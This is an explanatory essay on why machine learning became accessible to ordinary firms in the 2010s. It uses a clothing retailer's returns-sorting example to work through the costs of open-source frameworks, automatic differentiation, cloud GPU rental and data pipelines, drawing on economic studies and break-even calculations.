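# Why machine learning became accessible: free software, cloud computing and available data

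## What a machine-learning system needs, and what "accessible" means

Machine learning gets a computer to perform a task by fitting a model to examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence uses it, and businesses apply it to tasks ranging from recommending products to detecting fraudulent log-ins. Research on artificial intelligence goes back to the 1950s. For most of the time since, building a system that worked well took a research team and a lot of capital, and few organisations outside universities and large technology companies had either. In the 2010s, ordinary businesses could build or buy such a system for the first time.

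The usual explanation is that free software, computing power rented over the internet, and plentiful data together made machine learning accessible. To judge that explanation, readers need to know what a machine-learning system consists of and what it costs. They also need a definition of "accessible", because a firm that can rent a model is in a very different position from one that can make its own.

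### How a model is trained and used

Suppose a clothing retailer with 200 employees receives 100,000 returned garments a year. A warehouse worker photographs each one, and someone decides from the photograph whether it can go back on sale, needs cleaning or should be thrown away. The retailer would like a computer to make that decision. A programmer could try to write rules, such as counting a dark patch of a certain size on pale cloth as a stain, but that rule would mistake polka dots for stains.

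With machine learning, the staff instead gather old photographs and attach to each one the decision that a person made. These decisions are the labels. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, compares the model to a box with adjustable knobs. A photograph goes in and a decision comes out, and the positions of the knobs determine which decision. The knobs are the model's parameters, which are numbers, and a model may have many millions of them.

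Training means finding good positions for the knobs. The practitioner first splits the labelled photographs into a training set and a test set, then picks a formula, the objective function, that gives a score to any setting of the parameters. The score typically rewards agreement with the labels and also rewards simpler rules. Writing θ for all the parameters together, it has roughly this shape:

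score(θ) = fit to the training set − λ × complexity of the rule

Here λ is a weight that the practitioner chooses. No computer could try every combination of millions of parameters, so training proceeds in small steps. In the most common method, stochastic gradient descent, the software runs some photographs through the model, compares the output with the labels, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with more photographs, usually going through the whole collection many times.

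The final step is to try the model on the test set. Those photographs were not used in the fitting, so they show whether the model generalises, meaning that it also works on new cases. A model that passes this test can still fail later. The Council warned that even the best models can fail in unpredictable ways, and that people usually cannot give a simple explanation of why a trained model works.

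After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the retailer runs new photographs through the model with every return, a step called inference. The retailer trains the model only once, or every so often as the stock changes.

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Each small unit in a network combines several numbers into one and passes the result on. Deep learning accounts for most advances since 2012. *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (Varian, 2018) describes the earlier approach to image recognition, in which people wrote rules to pick out features such as colour, brightness and edges, and the computer predicted labels from those features. This "had limited success". Deep networks instead predict labels directly from the raw pixels.

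### The inputs and what they cost

Varian, an economist at Google, writes that deep learning requires labelled data, algorithms and hardware, as well as people who know how to manage them.

Most users get the algorithms through a framework, a software library such as TensorFlow that supplies the common parts of building and training a model. The leading frameworks are open-source, which means anyone may read, use and change the code without paying for a licence. The usual hardware is the GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers designed it for graphics, but it also suits deep learning. Dean (2022) explains in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that deep learning consists almost entirely of a few linear algebra operations, such as multiplying matrices, which GPUs do quickly. A firm can buy the chips or use cloud computing, which means renting computing power, storage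 and software over the internet and paying by use.

To use its photographs as data, the retailer has to collect them, store them in some order and link each one to the product and to the decision about it. Varian calls this a data pipeline and says that building it is often the most expensive part of a data infrastructure, because firms run odd old systems that are hard to connect. He considered skilled people "the main bottleneck" in 2018.

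The last requirement, which is easy to overlook, is a use worth paying for. Whether one exists depends on the split between fixed costs, which a firm pays whatever the volume of work, and variable costs, which grow with each item. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) treat training as a fixed cost for a given level of quality and inference as a cost that rises with use. The same service can be either kind of cost. A firm that builds a data centre has a fixed cost, while a firm that rents from one, as Varian points out, has a variable cost and can start very small.

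Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, put figures on all this for computer vision. From a case study of one six-month deep-learning project they took an engineering cost of $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance. Data and training come on top and grow steeply with the accuracy required. They also priced a "bare-bones" system, with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, at $165,000 plus $122,840 a year. The break-even point, which they call the minimum viable scale, is the volume at which the system's average cost per item equals the cost of having a person do it. If *F* is the fixed cost per year, *v* the variable cost per photograph and *h* the cost of a person's judgement on one photograph, the system pays when

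*F*/*N* + *v* < *h*, that is, when *N* > *F*/(*h* − *v*)

where *N* is the number of photographs a year. Suppose that a worker at the retailer costs $29 an hour with benefits and takes 30 seconds per photograph. Then *h* is about 24 cents, and sorting all 100,000 photographs costs some $24,000 a year. Spread the bare-bones system's starting cost over five years at 5% interest, as Svanberg and colleagues do, and *F* comes to about $159,000. Even if inference were free, the retailer would need about 660,000 returns a year to break even. With the full engineering cost it would need 2.6 million.

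So the retailer could have the code, the computers, the photographs and the engineers, and still have no good reason to build. Other firms face the same problem. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that automation would save firms money on tasks that account for only 23% of the wages US businesses spend on vision tasks, and 49% even at bare-bones cost. Li and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, allowed for firms automating part of a task and estimated about 11%. The exact shares deserve little weight because they are modelled, and the engineering cost behind the 23% comes from a single project. It is more certain that the shares are limited because most firms do too little of any one task to justify a large fixed cost.

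A supplier that serves thousands of firms can spread the fixed cost across all of them. It sells a prediction service, which means that it runs the model and customers pay a fee per request to use it over the internet. In 2018, according to Varian, the major cloud providers charged about a tenth of a cent to recognise an image. At that price, recognising the retailer's photographs for a year would have cost $100.

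### The retailer in 2008, 2018 and 2026

In 2008 the retailer would have had to run a small research project. Dean says computers became powerful enough for useful neural networks around that year, and only a handful of researchers were trying out GPUs. A group led by Rajat Raina reported in 2008 that a GPU ran some learning algorithms up to 72.6 times faster than the best version on an ordinary processor, but this was a laboratory result, not a product a retailer could buy. The practical option was to hire machine-vision specialists to write rules for identifying features of stains and tears, then fit a simpler model to those features. The results would probably have been poor, since even in 2011 the best system in the ImageNet contest, a public test of image recognition, had an error rate of 26%. By 2015 the best rate was 3.5%, compared with about 5% for people.

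The tenth-of-a-cent services were cheap, but their suppliers had trained them for general purposes, and a label such as "dress" would not show whether the hem was torn. By 2018 the retailer had two other options. An engineer could take a pretrained model, one that someone else had already trained, and adapt it with the retailer's own photographs. Or the retailer could try the product announced that January in Google's *Cloud AutoML*. Users, who at first had to request access, uploaded images through a drag-and-drop page, and Google's software trained a custom model that could be ready for real use in as little as a day. Urban Outfitters, a much larger clothing company, was evaluating the product to recognise patterns and neckline styles in product photographs, a task quite similar to sorting returns. The announcement is advertising, but in it Google concedes that only "a handful of businesses"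 then had the talent and budgets to make full use of machine learning.

In 2026 the retailer may not need to train a model. An employee can write a paragraph describing the three piles and send it with each photograph to a general-purpose model. Google Cloud lists one such model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, at $0.75 per million input tokens (the small pieces the software cuts text or images into) until the end of the year. Somebody still has to connect the service to the warehouse system and compare its answers with a few hundred decisions by experienced staff, to check how well the model tells a shadow from a stain. The labelled photographs that the retailer needed for training in 2018 are now used mainly for this check.

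### Three senses of "accessible"

Whether machine learning was "accessible" to the retailer in a given year depends on which of three abilities the word refers to:

- **Use:** the firm can get a model's answers on its own cases at a price worth paying.
- **Build:** the firm's own staff can train or adapt a model for the task and keep it working.
- **Match the best:** the firm can build a model as good as the strongest that exist at the time.

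Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish between democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance, and they warn against equating democratisation with better access. The usual explanation of why machine learning spread is about who could get the technology, so it leaves out profits and governance. Development covers both building a system and matching the best ones, which are worth separating because their costs differ so much. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* separates the cost of training a general model from the cost of customising it for one application. Li and colleagues add that moving from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy did.

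The retailer of 2026 can use machine learning without being able to build a system of its own or match the leading developers. It can even use a frontier model such as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which is offered to developers at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Yet if every supplier withdrew its service tomorrow, nobody on the retailer's staff could train a replacement. If the retailer then hired an engineer, the engineer could download an open-weight model (a pretrained model whose fitted numbers are available to download and run, subject to its licence) and adapt it to 20,000 old returns. The retailer would then be able to build its own system, but it would be no nearer to matching Anthropic or Google.

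In 2018, Fei-Fei Li of Google Cloud estimated that at most a few thousand people worldwide could build the very best deep-learning models, compared with some 21 million software developers. She gave the estimate to *MIT Technology Review*, and the blog post *Google’s Self-Training AI Turns Coders into Machine-Learning Masters* (pbokelly, 2018) repeats it.

Cloud AutoML falls between using machine learning and building it, though it is closer to use. The retailer would have ended up with a model trained on its own photographs, but Google's software did the training and the retailer's staff could not have repeated it elsewhere. Much of the enthusiasm of the period blurs this distinction. In a 2017 opinion piece, Hosanagar and Saxena, a Wharton professor and a Google product manager, compared machine learning to web publishing, which was once the work of specialists and is now open to anyone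 with WordPress or Shopify. The comparison fits using machine learning but not building it, since most people who run a shop on Shopify could not write Shopify's software.

### The joint-driver explanation

By the mid-2010s, writers commonly cited a combination of causes, though they did not always name the same causes or explain the same thing. The National Science and Technology Council attributed the wave of progress since about 2010 to "three factors that built upon each other": big data, better machine-learning methods and more powerful computers. TDWI's *Innovation in Machine Intelligence May Be Unstoppable* (2016) reports a formula from the Leading Edge Forum, a research group, in which big data, new software and hardware, and cloud computing add up to rapid innovation. *The Third Age of Artificial Intelligence* cites big data, machine learning and cloud computing.

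These accounts all concern why the technology improved, not why more organisations could get it. Hosanagar and Saxena argued that as recently as 2015 only companies like Google, Amazon and Apple had the data and computing to train sophisticated models, but that rented computing, open frameworks, simple tools and shared datasets were now enabling others to enter the field. Varian took a similar view, writing that training data and algorithms were available for free and cloud computing for a nominal charge. Varian and Saxena both worked for a company that sells cloud computing, which is a reason to check the claim but not to dismiss it.

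Set out as premises about access, the explanation runs as follows.

1. In the 2010s software, computing power and data each became cheap for an ordinary organisation.
2. Each of them was needed: an organisation that lacked any one would have stayed out, however cheap the other two.
3. Together they brought in adopters that would otherwise not have used machine learning.
4. Many of these adopters lack deep expertise, meaning the ability to judge, without the supplier's help, whether a model is valid for its use and to find out why it fails.

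The claim about prices is the simplest to check, one input at a time. The claim that a machine-learning system needs software, computing and data is stronger than it may look. Economists call inputs complementary when having more of one, or getting it more cheaply, makes the others more valuable, and these three could easily be complementary without each being indispensable. Who needs them also matters. The retailer of 2026 doesn't use a framework or train on data, but its supplier does both.

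The claim about new adopters is causal, and a rise in their number is not enough to support it, because the models were improving over the same years and that alone could have attracted customers. The claim about expertise does not follow from the others, because cheap inputs might have drawn in only firms that already employed specialists. That is what one would expect if skills were the bottleneck, as Varian believed. The concern about expertise is that a system can be easy to operate but hard to judge. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, observe that modern AI can seem "deceptively simple" to the person using it, and that untrained users may not recognise when it goes wrong or know how to fix it.

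## Free software: how open-source frameworks cut the skill needed to build a model

Machine-learning software was free long before most organisations could use it. *The history and future prospects of open data and open source software* (2021) dates the first open-source tool made specifically for AI, a library called Torch, to 2002. Thirteen years later, when Google released TensorFlow, only 60 of the listed companies that Rock (2022) studied in *Engineering value* had staff who reported deep-learning skills. The absence of a licence fee therefore explains little by itself. Machine learning became more accessible because people needed to know less to use the free code.

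### What each tool took over

Without a framework, an engineer training a neural network on the clothing retailer's photographs in 2010 would have had to write the model as a formula, use calculus to work out how the error depended on each parameter, program both to run on a GPU, and write the loop that adjusts the parameters. A series of libraries gradually automated most of this work.

Older kinds of machine learning, such as decision trees, were the easiest to package. They work well on tables of figures and less well on photographs. Scikit-learn, on the code-sharing site GitHub since 2010, offers many such methods through the same two commands. The `fit` command trains a model and `predict` applies it to new cases, so a user can swap one method for another by changing about one line. *Machine Learning in Python* (Raschka, Patterson and Nolet, 2020) attributes the library's popularity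 largely to this consistency. Scikit-learn's developers also admit only well-established algorithms, so a newcomer doesn't have to judge the latest research. The library is written for Python, which is easy to read but slow at arithmetic. Python's numerical libraries therefore do the heavy calculation in faster languages such as C and Fortran, which the user never sees.

Deep learning took longer to turn into easy-to-use software. Theano, from Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, took a model's formula, worked out the derivatives and generated code to run on a GPU. Users still had to write the model as formulas, and mistakes were hard to trace. Torch supplied ready-made network layers, but users had to learn Lua, a language few scientists used. Caffe, from the University of California, Berkeley, let users describe a standard image-recognition network in a text file and train it with hardly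 any programming, but they had to write any unusual layer in C++, including the code for its derivatives.

Google released TensorFlow on 9 November 2015. It grew out of DistBelief, a system the company started in 2011 for its own research and products. According to Rock, TensorFlow was simpler and more stable than Theano, Caffe or Torch, and the same software ran on a phone or on a machine with several GPUs. A firm could put a model into service without rewriting it for each device. But TensorFlow was awkward to program, because the user had to describe the whole calculation first and then run it as a separate step. Keras, which the engineer François Chollet released the same year, spared users such details by letting them list a model's layers and train it with a `fit` command like scikit-learn's. In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch, which runs each line of Python as it reaches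 it, so a user who gets a strange result can stop the program and look at the numbers. In 2019 Google built both Keras and this line-by-line execution into TensorFlow 2.

### Finding gradients automatically

The most specialised task these libraries automated is computing gradients. A parameter's gradient measures how fast the error rises as the parameter increases, so it shows which way each training step should move that parameter.

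Take a very small model, with one input *x* and two parameters, *w* and *b*, which predicts *wx* + *b*. If the correct answer is *t*, a common measure of the error, called the loss, is

*L* = (*wx* + *b* − *t*)²

Let *w* = 2, *x* = 3, *b* = 1 and *t* = 5. The model predicts 7, which is 2 too high, so the loss is 4. To get the gradients by hand, write *e* for the difference *wx* + *b* − *t* and use the chain rule, which multiplies the rates of change along the path from the parameter to the loss:

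∂*L*/∂*w* = 2*e* × *x* = 2 × 2 × 3 = 12

∂*L*/∂*b* = 2*e* × 1 = 2 × 2 × 1 = 4

Both gradients are positive, so both parameters should come down. If the software lowers each by a hundredth of its gradient, *w* becomes 1.88 and *b* becomes 0.96. The prediction drops to 6.6 and the loss to 2.56.

A framework gets the same gradients without anyone deriving a formula. As it calculates the loss, it records each elementary step: 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 + 1 = 7, then 7 − 5 = 2, then 2² = 4. It then goes through the steps in reverse, applying a derivative rule that the framework's programmers have supplied for each type of step. The rule for squaring gives 2 × 2 = 4. The subtraction and addition leave that at 4, which is the gradient for *b*. The rule for multiplication multiplies the 4 by the input, 3, to give 12, the gradient for *w*. In PyTorch, once the user has marked *w* and *b* as parameters, this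 takes two lines, `loss = (w*x + b - t)**2` and `loss.backward()`. The technique is called reverse-mode automatic differentiation.

Working backwards saves computation when the model is large. One could also estimate the gradient for *w* by nudging it to 2.001, running the model again and seeing the loss rise to about 4.012. But that takes an extra run for every parameter, so a model with a million parameters would need a million runs for each small step of training. One backward pass gives all million gradients and takes a few times as much computation as a single run.

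The calculation also suits a GPU. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and the gradient for each weight is a signal from the output side multiplied by an input, just as 12 was 4 × 3. Calculating all the gradients over a batch of photographs is a matrix multiplication. The framework includes GPU code for this and other common operations, so the user only has to specify which chip to use.

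Automatic differentiation, which frameworks use to compute gradients, is much older than the frameworks themselves. Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014), in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, trace it to the beginnings of computing. Its reverse mode is older than backpropagation, the special case used to train neural networks. Even so, machine-learning practitioners made "scant use" of the available tools. Researchers in machine learning and automatic differentiation knew so little of each other's work that they sometimes discovered the same results separately, as Baydin and Pearlmutter (2015) note in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*. Frameworks let people who had never heard of automatic differentiation use it every day. Users could also try a new network design quickly, because they no longer had to work out its derivatives by hand. They still had to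 supply good data, because a framework computes gradients from whatever labels it is given, including wrong ones.

### Which skills a library replaces

In *Nailing Prediction*, Bojinov, Yue and Hamilton measured how much ready-made modelling code matters. They ran a 48-hour contest in which teams of one or two people from leading US universities predicted which water pumps in Tanzania were working. They randomly assigned half of the 122 teams to use any library they liked. The other half could not use library code for anything more advanced than simple linear models, but could write such code themselves.

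Because of the restriction, teams lost almost 30% of the possible improvement over a simple baseline. Bojinov and colleagues retrained winning models on less and less data, and saw a loss of that size after removing 85% to 90% of the training examples. The best restricted team focused on building informative variables from the raw data, while the best unrestricted team tried several ready-made models and kept the most accurate.

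Libraries partly made up for a lack of general skill in data science, but only in teams that had experience with modelling tools. Bojinov and colleagues call this "tools-as-skills", meaning that the library contains some of the general skill and the user needs a narrower skill to operate it. They suggest that firms can train people for less by teaching the tool itself.

The contest is only partial evidence about ordinary firms. Just 68 teams submitted a score, most entrants were master's students, and the data was a table, so the contest did not test deep learning on images. It measured how well entrants performed, but the spread of machine learning also depends on how many people decide to learn it.

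### Who decides to learn

Rock, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, models that decision. Each worker has an ability θ, and learning the skill costs the worker 1/θ, so it is cheaper for the more able. If *m* is the extra pay that the skill brings, a worker learns it when

*m* ≥ 1/θ

Learning is just worthwhile for a worker with ability θ\* = 1/*m*, and everyone more able learns too. We can represent a tool that makes learning easier by multiplying the cost of learning by *k*, which is 1 before the tool arrives and smaller afterwards. The threshold is then θ\* = *k*/*m*, which falls as the tool improves.

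Suppose that learning a skill costs a worker of ability 1 $40,000 in time and fees, and that the skill brings $10,000 in extra pay before it goes out of date. In units of $40,000, *m* is 0.25 and the threshold is 4. If a new tool halves the cost of learning, the threshold drops to 2. A worker of ability 3 would have spent $13,333 to gain $10,000 but now spends $6,667, so learning the skill becomes worthwhile.

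How many people this brings in depends on how ability varies. Rock mentions a lognormal distribution as one possibility. If ability is lognormal with a median of 1, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the share of workers who learn rises from 8% to 24%. The newcomers then compete for jobs, which lowers the extra pay. If the extra pay falls to $8,000, the ability threshold is 2.5 and 18% of workers learn, still more than double the original 8%.

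Lower pay for the skill helps employers, especially those that already have the data systems and working methods to use it productively. If a recommendation system brings in $1 million a year and the specialists who run it are paid $800,000, cutting their pay by an eighth raises the yearly profit from $200,000 to $300,000. A company without such a system gains nothing until it builds one. Rock therefore predicts that the release of a tool like TensorFlow raises the stock-market value of companies that have already invested in AI, compared with those that have not.

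### TensorFlow and the stock market

To test this, Rock used LinkedIn profiles, with over 52 million skill records, to count the AI skills of listed companies' employees in each quarter from 2014 to 2017. Few people outside Google expected the release of TensorFlow, so Rock treats it as a natural experiment. The main regression has this form:

market value = β₁ × assets + β₂ × staff education + β₃ × AI skill + β₄ × (AI skill × after release) + other skills + firm effect + quarter effect + error

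AI skill enters as a logarithm, and "after release" is 0 before TensorFlow's release and 1 afterward. The firm effect removes fixed differences between companies, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect all of them. β₄ measures the extra value associated with AI skill after the release. Rock left Google out of the sample.

After the release, 1% more AI skill was associated with $7.2 million to $11.2 million more in market value, depending on the controls. Rock's headline figure of about $11 million comes from the top of that range. Excluding the fifth of companies with the most AI skill reduced the estimate to between $3.1 million and $3.3 million, which was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

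The estimates differ because a few large companies account for much of the effect. The regression measures value in dollars, so larger companies influence the result more. A 10% rise adds $30 billion to a company worth $300 billion and $300 million to one worth $3 billion. Rock also compared AI-using companies with a weighted group of others whose value had moved similarly before the release. The estimated gain was $1.6 billion per company for the 605 with any AI skill and $14.3 billion for the 60 with deep-learning skill. These figures are for the whole company, so they are not comparable with the amounts per 1%.

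Rock found no sign that AI skill made companies more productive at the time. Companies with more AI skill did not get significantly more revenue or value added from the same assets and staff. If AI skill did raise their share prices, investors must have been paying for profits they expected later.

It is less clear that TensorFlow was the cause. Rock accepts that something else in the same quarter could have started the growth in skills. Ben Braiek, Khomh and Adams (2018), in *The Open-Closed Principle of Modern Machine Learning Frameworks*, also found a jump in developers' interest in 2015 but attribute it to several releases, including Keras and Microsoft's CNTK. Companies with AI skills had tended to outperform others even before the release, so general enthusiasm for technology shares might produce a similar result. However, Rock found no comparable jump in the value of other skills,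 such as management, advertising or linear regression. The skill counts are also uncertain, because people write their own LinkedIn profiles and may add a fashionable term without knowing much about it.

The data show that many more people began to list deep-learning skills from late 2015, which fits the model. They are weaker evidence that free frameworks let new companies enter the field, because the gains in value went mostly to large companies that were already using AI.

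Developers' activity on GitHub is a clearer sign that more people were entering the field. Ben Braiek and colleagues found 4,099 projects there labelled "machine learning". The number of new projects rose every year from 2015, and Python was the most common language. They measured interest in each framework by counting the users who had starred it, which is similar to bookmarking it. A star doesn't prove that anyone used the software, and a GitHub project may be a student's exercise. But people outside the large technology companies were at least trying the tools.

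### Why companies give frameworks away

Writing a framework still takes skills that its users don't need. Professional researchers did much of the work on 20 leading frameworks, and Ben Braiek and colleagues found that these researchers typically had a doctorate. Companies pay for much of this work. Osborne, Ye and colleagues found that the host company made about 80% of the code changes in TensorFlow, in PyTorch while Meta ran it, and in Transformers, a library for pretrained models from the start-up Hugging Face (*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, 2024).

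Companies spend so much on software they don't sell partly because it helps them hire. When Google released TensorFlow, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the company was trying to attract developers and new staff. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's interview *Can Engineers Boost Corporate Value?* (2018), Rock said that skilled developers were rare and expensive, so technology companies released tools that would let more people learn. The model above predicts the same benefit to the employer.

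Google also had a reason to set the standard before someone else did. It had earlier developed MapReduce, a way of spreading a calculation over many machines, and outsiders built open-source versions. According to Rock, Google's employees would have needed retraining to use those versions. If everyone learns TensorFlow, a new recruit already knows Google's system.

Companies that release free software can also benefit from outside improvements. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's shareholders that the wide use of PyTorch had "been very valuable for us", because Meta could more easily take up research that others had done with it. Osborne (2024) quotes this in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, which examines 43 cases in which companies donated AI software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. The companies wanted outside contributors, lower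 development costs and influence over industry standards. Individual developers at the companies often pushed for the donation. Osborne relied on companies' pitches and blog posts, a questionnaire and interviews, so the study may miss motives that companies prefer not to discuss.

One motive for releasing free frameworks could be to sell computing. Google designed a chip, the TPU, to run TensorFlow models and rents it out through its cloud service. Ben Braiek and colleagues warn that free frameworks could act as "baits" that tie users to a supplier's cloud. Selling computing can't be the whole explanation, since Meta had no comparable cloud business when it released PyTorch.

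### Who controls a free framework

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) make a broader criticism of such motives in *Open (For Business)*, arguing that large technology companies use openness to entrench their dominance. A company that runs a popular framework can steer how others build AI so that their work fits its products. It also benefits from outsiders' unpaid improvements to the software. The chips, data and specialist staff that the largest models require remain concentrated in a few companies, even when the code is free. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) complain in the *Nature* paper *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that claims about open AI often leave this concentration unexamined.

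An open-source licence gives users some protection, because they can copy the code and develop it separately if the host takes a framework in a direction they dislike. Programmers call this forking. Osborne and colleagues note that the threat of a fork encourages a dominant company to keep other contributors happy. But when the host writes four-fifths of the changes, anyone who forks the framework has to replace a lot of paid work. The host can also put later versions under a different licence.

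Open Future, a European think tank, accepts much of the criticism without dismissing openness. Its *AI and the Commons* (2024) agrees that openness alone is no "magic bullet" and calls for public investment in digital infrastructure. Such investment would address the shortage of computing and data, which free software does not.

Another answer is for the company to give up control as well as the code, as Meta did in September 2022 when it handed PyTorch to the Linux Foundation. The code had been open for years, so the handover changed who could decide PyTorch's future without affecting anyone's right to use it. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, compared contributions before and after the handover. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher, while Meta's fell sharply after a brief increase, so the total number of contributors grew only a little. Nagle's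 research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, though the finding about Meta is unfavorable to the foundation.

The increase in outside contributions came from chip manufacturers. Companies that only used PyTorch, such as app developers and cloud providers, contributed no more than before. Yue and Nagle attribute this to what economists call hold-up. A chip manufacturer has to spend money to make its chips work with PyTorch, and while Meta was in charge, a later decision by Meta could have made that investment worthless. Once Meta gave up control, the risk shrank and the manufacturers invested more. This supports the critics' claim that control of a free framework gives a company power over others. It also shows that the company can give up some of that power, though it then does less of the work itself.

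The criticism matters less for access than for competition among the largest companies. The retailer's engineer gets the same gradients from PyTorch whoever controls the project, and can build a modest model without paying for the software. But the engineer does depend on someone continuing to maintain it. Theano's developers stopped major work on it in 2017, and its users had to move to other frameworks.

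PyTorch has since gained ground on TensorFlow. Transformers used to support both, but Hugging Face dropped TensorFlow from version 5, announced in December 2025. The PyTorch Foundation still hosts PyTorch and began hosting other AI projects in 2025, while Google still leads TensorFlow. Since late 2023, Keras has run on PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, a newer Google framework, so a team that uses Keras can switch between them without rewriting most of its code. An engineer at the retailer in 2026 would probably use PyTorch to adapt an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch, though either approach would still require a GPU.

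## Rented computing: how the cloud turned a large purchase into an hourly bill

The retailer can buy the GPU that its engineer needs, or rent one by the hour. Companies were already renting time on shared mainframes in the 1960s, but a start-up in the 1990s usually had to own its machines. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who recalled that anyone founding an internet company then had to buy servers, networking equipment, databases and storage to get started. He said newer companies were paying 100 to 1,000 times less per unit of computing.

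That comparison combines two changes: computers became far cheaper, and start-ups no longer had to buy them. Cloud computing was responsible mainly for the second. Renting affects when a firm pays and what it risks more than how much it spends in total.

### How a provider shares its machines

A cloud provider fills large buildings with computers and lets many customers use them in turn. Software called a hypervisor divides a physical computer into several virtual machines that behave like separate computers. When a customer asks for a machine, the provider's system starts one within minutes and charges for the time it runs. Once the customer stops it, another customer can use the same hardware.

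Sharing saves money because customers seldom all need their machines at once. Suppose that 100 firms each need a machine 10% of the time, at moments that have nothing to do with one another. If every firm buys its own, 90 of the 100 machines stand idle on average. A provider serving all of them would have 10 machines in use on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

so 19 machines, three standard deviations above the average, would be enough about 99.8% of the time. With 10,000 such customers, the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation only 30, so 1,090 machines give similar cover. The larger provider keeps about 8% of its machines spare on average, compared with almost half for the smaller one. Much of this saving disappears if customers all want machines at the same moment, as has happened with GPUs.

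*Cloud Computing, ICT Investments and Productivity* (Niebel and Schomburg, 2024) explains that large providers also get discounts on equipment, build some of it themselves and spread maintenance over many machines. Customers get part of the benefit. The paper cites an estimate that Amazon's real prices fell by 11% a year for databases and 17% a year for storage between 2009 and 2016. Prices fell faster from 2014, after Microsoft and Google had entered the market.

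### From a ten-cent server to managed training

Amazon opened its first storage service, S3, to outside developers in the spring of 2006. In August it began renting out virtual machines through a service called EC2. *Amazon EC2 Beta*, the announcement from the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), listed a price of 10 cents an hour for the equivalent of a 1.7 GHz processor with 1.75 GB of memory. A customer could run a website on one of these machines for about $72 a month, but without a GPU it would have been far too slow for training a deep network.

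Amazon began renting out machines with GPUs in November 2010, charging $2.10 an hour for a machine with two. An engineer who rented one still had to install a framework, match it to the GPU's driver software, copy the data across and remember to switch the machine off.

Providers took over much of that work from about 2017. Google opened Colaboratory to the public that year and soon added free GPUs. Colaboratory is a notebook, a web page where the user types code and sees the result underneath. The code runs on Google's computers, so a student with a Google account could train a small network for free. A business could hardly depend on it, because Google limits how long free sessions last and does not guarantee a GPU. In November 2017 Amazon released SageMaker, a managed training service. The customer supplies the data and a training script, and the service starts the machines, runs the script,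 saves the model and shuts the machines down.

EC2 had a single type of machine in 2006 and now has more than 1,200, according to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2*. In 2023 Amazon also began letting customers reserve blocks of GPUs for a future date. This option suggests that customers could not count on getting a GPU on the day, though AWS presents it as making machine learning more democratic.

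### The rent-or-buy sum

Take a machine with one powerful GPU that costs $40,000 to buy or $4 an hour to rent. These are round figures for illustration. Renting and buying cost the same after

$40,000 / $4 = 10,000 hours

If the firm expects the machine to last three years, or 26,280 hours, buying is cheaper than renting when the firm will use it more than 38% of that time, before counting power and staff.

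An owner has to pay for those too. Let *P* be the purchase price, *M* the cost of space, repairs and staff time over the three years, *e* the electricity for an hour of use, and *r* the hourly rent. Buying is cheaper when the hours of use, *H*, satisfy

*P* + *M* + *eH* < *rH*, that is, when *H* > (*P* + *M*)/(*r* − *e*)

If *M* is $5,000 a year and *e* is 15 cents, the break-even point rises to about 14,300 hours, or 54% of the three years.

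| Hours of use in three years | Cost of renting | Cost of owning |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $800 | $55,030 |
| 5,000 | $20,000 | $55,750 |
| 14,286 | $57,143 | $57,143 |
| 26,280 (non-stop) | $105,120 | $58,942 |

The answer is sensitive to the rent. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists a price of $2.73 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a powerful GPU from 2022, on one rental marketplace on 8 October 2026. At that rent, with the other figures unchanged, the firm would have to use its machine 81% of the time before owning paid off. If it could sell the machine for $10,000 after three years, the figure would drop to 66%.

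Renting is most valuable to a firm that doesn't yet know whether its idea will work. Suppose that testing an idea takes 200 hours, that one idea in ten succeeds, and that a successful one will keep a machine busy for years. A firm that buys the machine first spends $40,000 to find out. A firm that rents for the test, and buys only after a success, spends on average

$800 + 0.1 × $40,000 = $4,800

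Even if the first firm could resell a barely used machine for half its price, its average cost would be $22,000.

Renting also lets a firm run many tests at the same time. An engineer who wants to compare 20 versions of a model, each needing 10 hours of training, would wait more than eight days for one machine to finish. Twenty rented machines can do it in 10 hours if the supplier has that many available, and the rent is $800 either way.

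For steady heavy users, however, renting costs more than owning. In the table, a firm that rents non-stop pays almost 80% more than an owner. Dropbox, a file-storage company founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved to its own to reduce the cost per file. "Nobody is running a cloud business as a charity," one of its vice presidents said in an interview that Ewens and colleagues quote.

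Renting clearly suits the clothing retailer. Adapting a pretrained model to 20,000 old photographs might take 10 hours on a smaller GPU, such as the L40S that Mills lists at 97 cents an hour. One attempt would cost less than $10, and 20 would cost less than $200. The bare-bones system that Svanberg and colleagues priced needed $165,000 of upfront engineering, so the computing bill is too small to affect the retailer's decision much.

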